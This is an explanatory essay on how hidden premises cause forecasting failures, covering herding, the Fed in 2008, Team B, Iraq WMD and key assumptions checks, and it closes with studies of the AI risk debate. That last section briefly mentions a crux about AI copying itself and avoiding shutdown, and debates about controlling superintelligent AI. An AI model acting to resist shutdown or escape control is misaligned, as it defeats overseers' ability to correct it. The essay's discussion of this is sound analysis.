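Some invented numbers show what follows. Half of all managers are able. An able manager's research is right 80 per cent of the time, and any two able managers get the same result. For everyone else, research is a coin toss. The project is as likely to succeed as to fail. Ruth invests, but Karl's research is unfavourable. If employers take both decisions as honest reports of the managers' research, they will put these probabilities on Karl's being able:

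| Karl's decision | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, like Ruth | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Refuses | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Karl's unfavourable result cancels Ruth's favourable one, so he thinks success and failure equally likely and can give the two outcomes equal weight. He should copy her. If they are both wrong, his reputation suffers little, because two able managers could have made the same mistake. Being wrong alone would ruin it, and even being right alone would do it some harm, since two able managers would not have disagreed.

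Now suppose success would earn the company $1 million and failure would cost it $1.5 million. Karl expects the investment to lose $250,000 on average, but he makes it anyway. He would have invested whatever his research had shown, so employers who understand his position learn nothing from his decision. It adds no evidence in favour of the project beyond Ruth's decision.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result depended on able managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that it usually does not. In the example, if able managers' errors are independent, Karl can expect a reputation of 45 per cent whether or not he copies Ruth, but only because success and failure were equally likely at the start. If the project had started with a 60 per cent chance of success, he could expect 48 per cent by copying her and 42 per cent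 by refusing. Betting on the likelier outcome makes him look more able, so he again ignores his own research.

People may copy one another even if they have no careers to protect. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes investors who decide one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did but not why. Once those who have invested outnumber those who have refused by two, the next investor should invest even if his own research suggests otherwise. Everyone after him should do the same, so their decisions add no information. If each investor's research is right 55 per cent of the time, the eventual herd is wrong 43 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for an investor working alone.

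These models show that herding can be rational, but they don't measure how often it happens. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that people who respond the same way to the same news look just like a herd, and that trading records seldom reveal anyone's motive. The IMF staff gave more direct evidence when they told evaluators that dissent could end a career, though they were explaining their own institution's failure after the fact.

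Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) found a better test in the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and was going to publish them. Hansen and colleagues compared the discussions before and after, and found evidence that fear for their reputations made members conform more but also prepare more carefully. The benefit from preparation seemed to be larger than the harm from conformity. So career concerns do push experts towards agreement, but removing those concerns could also remove a reason to do the work properly.

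### What the Federal Reserve's committee failed to connect

The published transcripts also record the committee's discussions as the 2008 financial crisis approached. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) argue that the members were slow to recognise the crisis because they interpreted the economy through macroeconomic theory. That theory deals mainly with totals such as output, employment and inflation. It treats a fall in house prices chiefly as a reason for households to spend less, and at the time it largely left out which banks held mortgage bonds and how those banks borrowed.

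An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, covers meetings from 2000 to 2008. The researchers used topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and measures how much of each discussion belongs to each group. Macroeconomic topics dominated throughout. Members also discussed housing, subprime mortgages and the securities that banks made from them, but they treated these as separate subjects and never connected them to explain how foreclosures could bring down banks and then the economy. The researchers' reading of the transcripts supported this result.

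Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. When the Federal Open Market Committee met the next day, its members still showed little awareness that a serious economic meltdown had begun, and they left interest rates unchanged. Fligstein and colleagues found that members generally interpreted uncomfortable facts positively and treated anomalies as normal.

Unlike the students, the committee members already had the main facts, so better sharing would not have been enough. They had no reason to connect those facts because their premise about what matters in an economy led them to discuss them separately.

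The transcripts are good evidence that the members failed to make the connection, but weaker evidence that macroeconomics was the cause. A committee that sets interest rates will talk about inflation and employment whatever theory it holds. Free-market ideology and the Fed's routines could also have kept members from connecting the subjects. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study a committee with similar duties but a different theory, or a period when the theory changed and the duties didn't.

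### The hindsight objection

The researchers who studied the transcripts knew which subjects the committee should have connected. In 2006, its members would have had to pick those subjects from hundreds of others, most of which turned out not to matter.

The same objection applies to every failure in this history. A forecast depends on more premises than anyone could list, but investigators focus on the one that proved false, and nobody holds an inquiry into the rest. The WMD Commission acknowledged this danger in *Case Study*, calling 20/20 hindsight "an occupational hazard" of such commissions.

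The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an ending thought it was more likely than people who were told none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened.

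Suppose an estimate depends on 20 independent premises, and analysts correctly give each a 5 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. An inquiry can therefore usually find a false premise and blame the analysts for trusting it, even though they judged every premise correctly. They would have made a mistake only if they had forgotten to multiply the probabilities, and so put more than 36 per cent confidence in a conclusion that needs all 20 premises to be true and has no other argument supporting it.

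Challenging premises can also lead analysts to abandon true ones. If five of 100 premises are false, and a reviewer challenges four of those five along with a fifth of the 95 true ones, then 19 of the reviewer's 23 challenges are mistaken. If analysts abandoned every premise the reviewer challenged, most of what they gave up would be true.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying only on evidence that was available at the time. For example, nobody needs hindsight to criticise the CIA for refusing to get the Italian rocket's specifications. But a dissenter's early warning is less impressive than it looks, because on most important questions almost every assumption has had its doubters, and after a failure people remember the ones who were right.

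### Team B

American intelligence underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s. By the mid-1970s, critics argued that analysts had made this mistake because they took it for granted that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear weapons as a way to deter a war that neither side could win.

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed three panels of outsiders to study the agency's secret evidence and write competing assessments. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, the one usually called "Team B". It accused the CIA's analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming the enemy thinks as they do, and concluded that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

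In *Team B*, Anne Hessing Cahn (1993), a scholar of arms control, compared the panel's claims with later evidence. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound. It suggested that the navy might already have deployed one, rather than concluding that there was probably no such system. Analysts of Iraq later made the same mistake when searches found nothing.

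Pipes was partly right. Warsaw Pact plans that Poland released in 2005 included heavy nuclear strikes on Western Europe, so Soviet commanders had certainly prepared to fight with nuclear weapons. But the plans do not show that Soviet leaders expected to win an all-out nuclear war, much less that they had the weapons the panel imagined.

It's hard to say how much harm the Team B exercise did. Accounts of it reached the press within weeks, and several of the panel's members later campaigned for higher military spending. The official estimates of the following decade also exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would improve, but Team B was only one influence on them.

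It was right to challenge the premise, but the panel's members were already known for their dark view of the Soviet Union, and a Senate committee criticised that choice in 1978. Nobody applied the same scrutiny to the panel's own premise, that Soviet leaders would build nearly everything that might help them win.

### Iraq before and after 1991

American agencies had made the opposite mistake about Iraq before 2002. According to *Case Study*, they judged in November 1990 that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme to build one. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing many different ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

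The agencies had relied on the premise that they would have noticed a large nuclear programme. They were right to give it up, and a calculation shows how far their views should have moved. Suppose that analysts start with a 50 per cent probability that a programme exists, and that they would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability falls to 9 per cent. If they then learn that they would detect a real one only 30 per cent of the time, the probability should rise to 41 per cent. That is a large correction, but finding nothing still cannot raise the probability above the original 50 per cent.

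Iraq's success in hiding its first nuclear programme strongly influenced some analysts' assessments throughout the 1990s, and its continued deception of inspectors added to their suspicions. In 1994 the agencies agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild the programme in secret, although they thought it had not yet started.

By 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but they could not tell whether the five to seven years had already begun. They were honest about what they did not know, but their uncertainty meant that more time without any sign of a programme would do little to reassure them.

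This overcorrection only partly explains the mistake of 2002, since Iraq also gave the agencies new reasons for suspicion. But some agencies went from the sound lesson of 1991, that they might miss a programme, to assuming that if they saw nothing, Iraq was hiding it. Under that assumption, failing to find a programme could never count as evidence that there wasn't one.

### Jervis on better methods

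Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had reviewed the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, thought the inquiries into Iraq expected too much from better methods. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he agreed that the analysts had made serious errors. But he argued that without those errors they would have been less certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and still would not have concluded that it had none.

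Given Saddam Hussein's record, and the harm his country was suffering because he obstructed inspectors, hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation. He had in fact got rid of the weapons but still behaved as if he had something to hide, which would have seemed a stranger explanation. Jervis also objected that the inquiries looked only at a failure. Analysts always interpret reports in light of what they already believe, and are often right to. To show that this habit caused the mistake, an inquiry would have to compare failures with successes.

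The WMD Commission largely agreed with him. It thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know, but it did not claim that good analysts would have discovered the truth.

Jervis's argument is more convincing for chemical and biological weapons than for the nuclear programme. Until early 2001 the agencies had not judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the commission blamed their later error mainly on the aluminium tubes. If the CIA had recognised the tubes as rocket parts, most agencies might well have kept their earlier view. The Department of Energy did not rely on the tubes and still believed that Iraq had revived the programme, but its other evidence was weak.

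Lowering confidence in a conclusion can change what someone should do, even if the conclusion stays the same. Suppose a correction lowers the estimated probability of a threat from 90 per cent to 65. Someone who will act only if the threat is at least 80 per cent likely should no longer act, while someone whose threshold is 50 per cent should still act.

### Scoring premises

To answer the hindsight objection properly, experts would have to record the premises of a judgment in advance, including those their opponents accept. They would estimate how much the judgment depends on each premise and how likely each is to fail. Years later, someone would score all the premises, including the ones that held. If about five in every 100 premises given a 5 per cent chance of failing had failed, the experts would have judged them well, and the famous failures would be the few expected at that rate. If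 20 had failed, the experts would have been overconfident. To learn whether challenging premises helps, researchers would also need a comparison group of similar experts who did not challenge theirs.

The best-known scoring projects have mostly graded conclusions. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they were very accurate, and that the analysts had been too cautious more often than too confident. This supports the objection, because anyone who knew only the famous failures would expect a much worse record. But analysts with a good average can still occasionally fail on the questions that matter most, and the scores don't show which premises they relied on.

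Philip Tetlock came closer to scoring premises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political forecasters. He asked experts how likely an event was if their own view of the forces at work was correct, and how likely it was if their main rivals' view was correct. The two answers implied how much the experts should change their minds once the outcome was known. When the outcome favoured their rivals, experts changed their minds much less than their answers implied. Many explained that they had been almost right, or wrong only about the timing. Tetlock's method tests the views on which rivals differ. A premise that the experts shared with their rivals would have affected both answers, so comparing them could not show that it was false.

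## How a key assumptions check works and what tests of it show

Someone has to write down a shared premise before anyone can score it. American intelligence analysts learn a procedure for this, the *key assumptions check*, in which an analyst or a team lists the premises of a judgment and tests each one. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) includes it among the *structured analytic techniques*, which are step-by-step methods meant to protect analysts from common errors of reasoning.

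### The four steps

The US Army's handbook for red teams, *RT Handbook v6*, sets out the check in four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that the judgment relies on.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that must be true for the judgment to stand, and name the conditions or information that would undermine them.

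A key assumptions check takes an hour or two. Analysts ideally do it at the start of a project, and they can repeat it any time before they settle on a judgment.

The handbook also lists questions to ask about each premise, and some of them fit the famous failures closely. One is whether the premise could have been true in the past but be less so now. The Israeli belief that Egypt would wait for long-range aircraft was roughly right until late 1972. Another is what explains the analysts' confidence. Mortgage analysts could have cited only three decades of rising house prices, which included no earlier boom like the one they were in. A third is what information might undermine the premise. Analysts who took both Iraq's denials and the empty searches as signs of concealment would have struggled to name any, which should have worried them.

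The fourth step can mislead people who take it literally. In the reservoir example, the water still had a 25 per cent chance of lasting if the town upstream took more than its share. The agreement with that town therefore did not strictly have to hold, so the engineers would cross their most worrying premise off the list. They would keep the premise that the dam will stand, which was almost certain. Load-bearing premises are easier to identify with another of the handbook's questions, which asks whether the judgment would change significantly if the premise proved wrong.

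Another limitation is that the team examines premises one at a time. It could check three emergency pumps, find each reliable, and never ask whether they share a power line. To catch a common-cause failure like this, someone has to list "the pumps will not fail together" as a separate premise.

### The Washington sniper

In October 2002, a sniper killed ten people in and around Washington over three weeks. The primer uses this case as its example, and the web page *Key Assumptions Check* summarises it. The working theory was that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The check splits this theory into five premises. The probabilities below are invented to match the primer's verbal assessments.

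| Premise | Assessment | Invented probability | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely | 90% | Correct |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely | 90% | He had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but risky to rule out others | 75% | He was Black |
| He has military training | Possible | 50% | He was an Army veteran |
| He drives a white van | Credible witness, but a very common vehicle | 60% | He drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

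If the five premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 18 per cent. At least one is therefore probably false, even though each sounds plausible.

The van was an especially poor premise to rely on. If the witness was wrong, the police were looking for the wrong vehicle, and even if the witness was right, they had narrowed the search very little, because more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs.

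The primer's example is less impressive as evidence because the CIA wrote it after the police had caught the killers. Some of the doubts did exist at the time. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind random shootings, cold premeditation*, published while the sniper was still at large, the criminal profiler Robert Ressler said the complexity of the attacks made it likely that two people were involved. The point about white vans didn't need hindsight either. But listing the five premises was easy because investigators were already using all of them in their description. The example therefore shows how to challenge premises once they have been stated, but it doesn't show how to find unstated ones.

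### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

A key assumptions check ends with a list of premises and what might undermine them. Assumption-based planning, as Dewar and colleagues describe it, has two steps for identifying the load-bearing and vulnerable premises, then three more for deciding what an organisation should do about them.

The third step is to define signposts. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. Planners also need to consider the different ways a premise could fail, because each may need its own signpost. Israeli officers in 1973 were in effect relying on one signpost, the arrival of long-range aircraft in Egypt. That signpost could not reveal Sadat's decision to fight without the aircraft.

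The fourth step is to define *shaping actions*, which are meant to keep a premise from failing, or to make it fail if that would be welcome. Planners first work out how much control they have over the premise. The fifth step is to define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the premise fails anyway. Planners find these by imagining a plausible world in which the premise has already failed and making a new plan for it.

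The reservoir engineers might use a week of river flow below the agreed level as a signpost. A shaping action would be to help the town upstream repair its leaking pipes, so that it has less need to take extra water. A hedging action would be to drill wells now. The wells would be useful even if the engineers had badly misjudged the chance of a broken agreement, whereas a signpost is useful only if it appears early enough for them to act.

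Dewar and colleagues judged their method by whether planners found it useful, and by that measure they called it a success. They did not claim to have proved that it improves plans, and planners can find a method useful without making better plans. They wrote that nobody could prove an improvement in the short term, and that even following a single plan for years would not prove it unless a competing plan ran alongside.

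### Premortems and devil's advocates

In a *premortem*, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has already failed. Each writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them. A key assumptions check works back from the argument for a plan to its premises, whereas a premortem starts from the failure, so it can bring up causes that nobody had recognised as part of the argument. For example, an engineer might write that the treatment works caught fire, and the team would realise that it had been counting on treated water, not just a full reservoir. Writing privately also lets people record what only they know before the discussion turns to shared knowledge.

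The experiments on premortems support a narrower claim than the technique's popularity suggests. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, found that people explained an imagined event more fully when they treated it as certain, and that whether they placed it in the past or the future mattered much less. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been too confident, and the experiment did not test whether the plan would have worked.

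A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes his own case. According to *RT Handbook v6*, the practice probably began in the Roman Catholic Church, which appointed someone to find reasons why a candidate should not become a saint. The advocate tries to prove the opposite of the accepted conclusion, first with the existing evidence, including any that others have dismissed, and then with new evidence. The key assumptions check doesn't include this search for evidence. An advocate assigned to argue that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for rockets would have had a strong reason to get the Italian rocket's specifications, which the CIA declined to obtain.

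Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that sought consensus. The groups with an advocate made better recommendations and surfaced better assumptions. Groups that debated opposing plans built on opposite assumptions did better still at surfacing assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which may help explain why organisations seldom use these methods.

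Dissent seems to work better when it is sincere. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a group member who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than one who was playing a part. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a review for RAND, cites research in which a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side. An appointed sceptic is also easy to discount, because everyone knows that objecting is his job. The head of Ipcha Mistabra had that disadvantage when he issued his warnings in 2023.

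### RAND's review of 63 intelligence products

Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. Ten years later, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodology specialists, and found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or whether the techniques helped.

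They also read 63 finished products from 2013 and 2014. The National Intelligence Council, listed in the table, produces assessments for the intelligence agencies as a whole.

| Products | Number read | Number using a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four selected issues | 20 | 8 |
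| Total | 63 | 18 |

The reviewers found signs of a structured technique in 29 per cent of the products, even though they had deliberately included long CIA papers, where they expected to find the most. Analysts may have used some techniques without mentioning them, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all included a note on how the analysts had done the research.

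Most of the 18 products used alternative scenarios. Only one, a CIA assessment, was based on a key assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what they did not know, asked whether it had once been true but no longer was, and worked out what would follow if it was wrong. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on it. Artner and colleagues thought the assessment was effective, but better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

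In the study, products that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. In the others, analysts mostly expected the present situation or current trends to continue and did not question the assumptions behind that view. Papers with an explicit assumptions check also distinguished assumptions from conclusions particularly clearly.

The comparison is suggestive at best. A paper built on three scenarios will naturally discuss more outcomes than a paper with one forecast. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique, and the analysts who chose to use one may already have been more open-minded. Artner and colleagues did not examine whether the judgments proved accurate, and they presented their review as a pilot for a larger one.

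The reviewers found that listing premises can become a formality. Many National Intelligence Council products listed key assumptions near the beginning but offered no alternative hypotheses. One memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge, and nobody had weighed the evidence for it or asked what would happen if it were wrong.

### A controlled test of a related technique

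Researchers have paid more attention to another structured technique, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. She then adds up only the negative scores and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

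*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this rule can go wrong. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. The second ranks higher because its negative scores total −1 and the first's total −2, although four of the five pieces strongly support the first.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half to be trained in the technique and then use it on a problem. The others could solve the problem however they liked.

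Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was in the region and had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke. They also knew how common each characteristic was within each tribe. The largest tribe made up 45 per cent of the population, but given all the evidence, the man was most likely to belong to a smaller one, with a probability of 46 per cent.

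| What the analysts did | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of how common each tribe was | 12% | 52% |
| Considered which evidence best distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether a change in assumptions would alter the conclusion | 60% | 4% |

The training changed how the analysts worked but had no clear effect on their accuracy. They were much less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, which the technique does not mention. Only five of the 25 followed the rule to count only negative scores, and nine reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables.

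Mandel and colleagues found that the probabilities given by the same 50 analysts were slightly more accurate in the untrained group. This finding comes from the same experiment, so it isn't an independent test. With 25 people in each group, the result in the first row of the table is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29, so a moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

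The experiment is even weaker evidence about the key assumptions check. The experimenters told the analysts that the prisoner had taken a truth serum and that all the information was accurate, and gave them the full list of possible tribes. They needed these conditions to have a correct answer to score, but the conditions left the analysts no false premise to find. The most relevant result, in the last row of the table, is that training can get analysts to ask what would happen if an assumption changed, which hardly any did without it.

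Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up correctly and then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the typical error by 61 per cent. But, as with polls, averaging would not have removed a false premise that all 50 analysts shared.

### The dispute over structured techniques

Reviewers disagree sharply about the research. In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed twelve structured techniques and wrote that the analysis of competing hypotheses was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, reject it. The studies were small, several had no suitable comparison group, and almost none measured accuracy. In one study, the technique reduced bias among people with no experience of intelligence work but not among analysts.

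Some of the research findings are positive. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. These results are too mixed to justify either Coulthart's confidence or a claim that structured methods never work.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, make two criticisms of the whole family of techniques. The first is that most biases have an opposite, as overconfidence does in underconfidence, and a technique designed to correct one may cause the other. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were already too cautious on average. If a key assumptions check made such analysts less sure of everything, their forecasts would become less accurate.

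They also object that splitting one judgment into many small ones creates more places for random error. Two teams checking the same report may list different premises and rate them differently, and a tidy table can hide how arbitrary the ratings were. The British experiment gives this some support, since only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence.

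Defenders of the techniques put less weight on accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that even if structured methods improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record of the reasoning that others can review and compare with events. This is currently the best argument for the key assumptions check, because without a written list of premises, nobody can later count the ones that held as well as the ones that failed. Gustafson also argues that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, which is plausible but much harder to show because catastrophes are rare.

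A small study gives more direct support for listing premises. Dhami and colleagues report that Murukannaiah and others trained 20 students to use one of two computer tools. One tool supported the ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses. The other also prompted users for the premises behind their conclusions and showed them critical questions about those premises. Students who used the second tool stated their assumptions more explicitly, searched their own beliefs more completely, and produced reasoning that was easier to repeat. It is unclear whether they also reached better conclusions.

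The evidence supports the claim that structured questions lead people to state more of their premises and to consider what would happen if those premises changed. This may sometimes prevent a serious mistake, but these studies do not show that it does. When a judgment could lead to war, it may be worth spending an hour or two on the check even if it rarely changes anything. The case is weaker for a short daily report, and nearly everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts consider structured techniques too time-consuming.

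### Premises a group cannot see

The second step of the check, listing unstated premises, is the hardest. *RT Handbook v6* describes hidden assumptions as ideas that people believe, "often unconsciously", and therefore seldom examine. Analysts have to write these ideas down, but the check gives them little help in noticing them.

People usually notice a premise when they can imagine it being false. If doctors had listed the premises behind treating ulcers with rest and bland food, they would probably have written that stress or diet causes ulcers, because they were arguing about that. They would have written "no bacteria can live in the stomach" only if one of them had thought of infection as a possible cause. If none of them had, the list would have looked complete without that premise.

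Adding more people helps only if they are likely to notice different things. Suppose each of ten people has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular hidden premise. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If they all had the same training, and so would either all notice it or all miss it, the probability is still 10 per cent. In 2021, a group made up only of specialists on the Russian army might have listed many assumptions but few about the Ukrainian army. One officer who had trained Ukrainian troops could have added more to the list than several more specialists on the Russian army.

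Outsiders will question many premises that specialists have good reasons to accept, and they have hidden premises of their own, as Team B did. Their suggestions are best treated as ideas to test, so somebody must have the time and authority to test them. The IMF's experts outlined a systemic banking crisis in a background paper, but nobody followed it up.

Software can now serve as a kind of outside reviewer. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, Scott Roberts used the language model GPT-4 in 2025 to look for assumptions in a published report on North Korean computer workers. It found about 30, "of varying quality". Because the model received the report in pieces, it often missed evidence elsewhere in the text that supported an assumption. Newer models are far more capable and can read a long report whole. But language models learn from what people have written, so they may not flag a premise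 that a profession has never questioned in print.

Some premises are hidden in the question that analysts have to answer. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends spending five or ten minutes on the question itself before starting work. Analysts can reword it, reverse it, or ask why someone wants to know and then ask why again about the answer. One of the primer's examples of a badly framed question is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" Reversing it raises the question of whether Iraq had any such weapons, which the agencies had largely left out of their 2002 collection plans. But the agency chose this example years after the search had found no stockpiles, so it does not show that analysts would have spotted the problem beforehand.

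## What the AI risk debate disputes and what it leaves unsaid

Language models can also list the premises of a whole debate, a task too large for any team of analysts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) applies them to nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The guests include some of the best-known people on both sides of the AI risk debate.

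Two models separately broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models also inferred unstated premises that a guest's argument needed to make sense. They extracted 1,943 conclusions, each typically resting on about five premises. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, the guest had left at least one premise unsaid.

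The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and had the models find where the arguments in each pair contradicted each other. They called a contradiction a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled. In the table, the second column covers all the arguments about AI, and the last two columns cover only the pairs on existential risk.

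| Kind of premise | How often speakers left it unsaid | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is good or bad | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What a word means | 39.7% | about 5% | about 4% |
| What causes what | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What is true now | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What will happen | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |

Opponents disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as the number of forecasts would suggest, and about current facts only half as often. In arguments about AI companions, the same method classed about a third of all contradictions as conflicts over values. This is some evidence that the models didn't just miss such conflicts in the risk debate because speakers don't mention their values.

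Unstated premises can matter a great deal. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI, relied on the premise that no one has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He left unsaid his premise that it is extraordinary to claim AI could destroy humanity. Many people worried about AI would dispute that premise.

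Koçak and colleagues also compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated. They found seven contradictions, three of which are root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to disasters that allow no second chance. Settling the first would also settle the other four contradictions.

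Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. However, they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, not against the interviews, and they did not check the comparisons between speakers. The guests of one podcast are also a narrow sample of the debate.

Like double crux, the method searches for contradictions, so it can't find premises that both sides share. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and the low rate of disagreement over facts suggests that many other opponents do too. They may agree because the facts are well established, or because neither side has checked them. The researchers have released their data, so somebody could search it for unstated premises that both sides share.

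### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought opponents in the AI risk debate together to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, but the project ran in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, so its forecasts reflect an earlier stage of the debate.

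Eleven participants were specialists concerned about AI, and eleven were sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 25% | 0.10% |
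| The same, after the project | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Many of those who changed their forecasts did not credit the arguments they had heard. This is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 per cent said it had, 24 per cent said it had not, and the rest said it was complicated.

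The participants' main task was to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7 percentage point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

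As the third row of the table shows, both groups were about 90 per cent sure that very capable AI would arrive by 2100, so this premise could not be a crux. But if a catastrophe requires such systems, learning that they would not arrive by then would cut the concerned group's forecast from 20 per cent to almost nothing.

The institute reported that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the claim that began the concerned group's own summary: "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely".

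This omission could explain a large difference in the forecasts. Suppose ten independent events each have an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. That is the probability of a catastrophe if catastrophe requires all ten, but if survival requires all ten, the probability of a catastrophe is about 89 per cent. Two people could agree on all ten probabilities and still reach opposite conclusions because they assume different outcomes by default.

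The institute also found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is sensible if the peers judge for themselves, but their change of mind is much weaker evidence if they are all watching one another, like the investors in the models of herding.

### Later rounds

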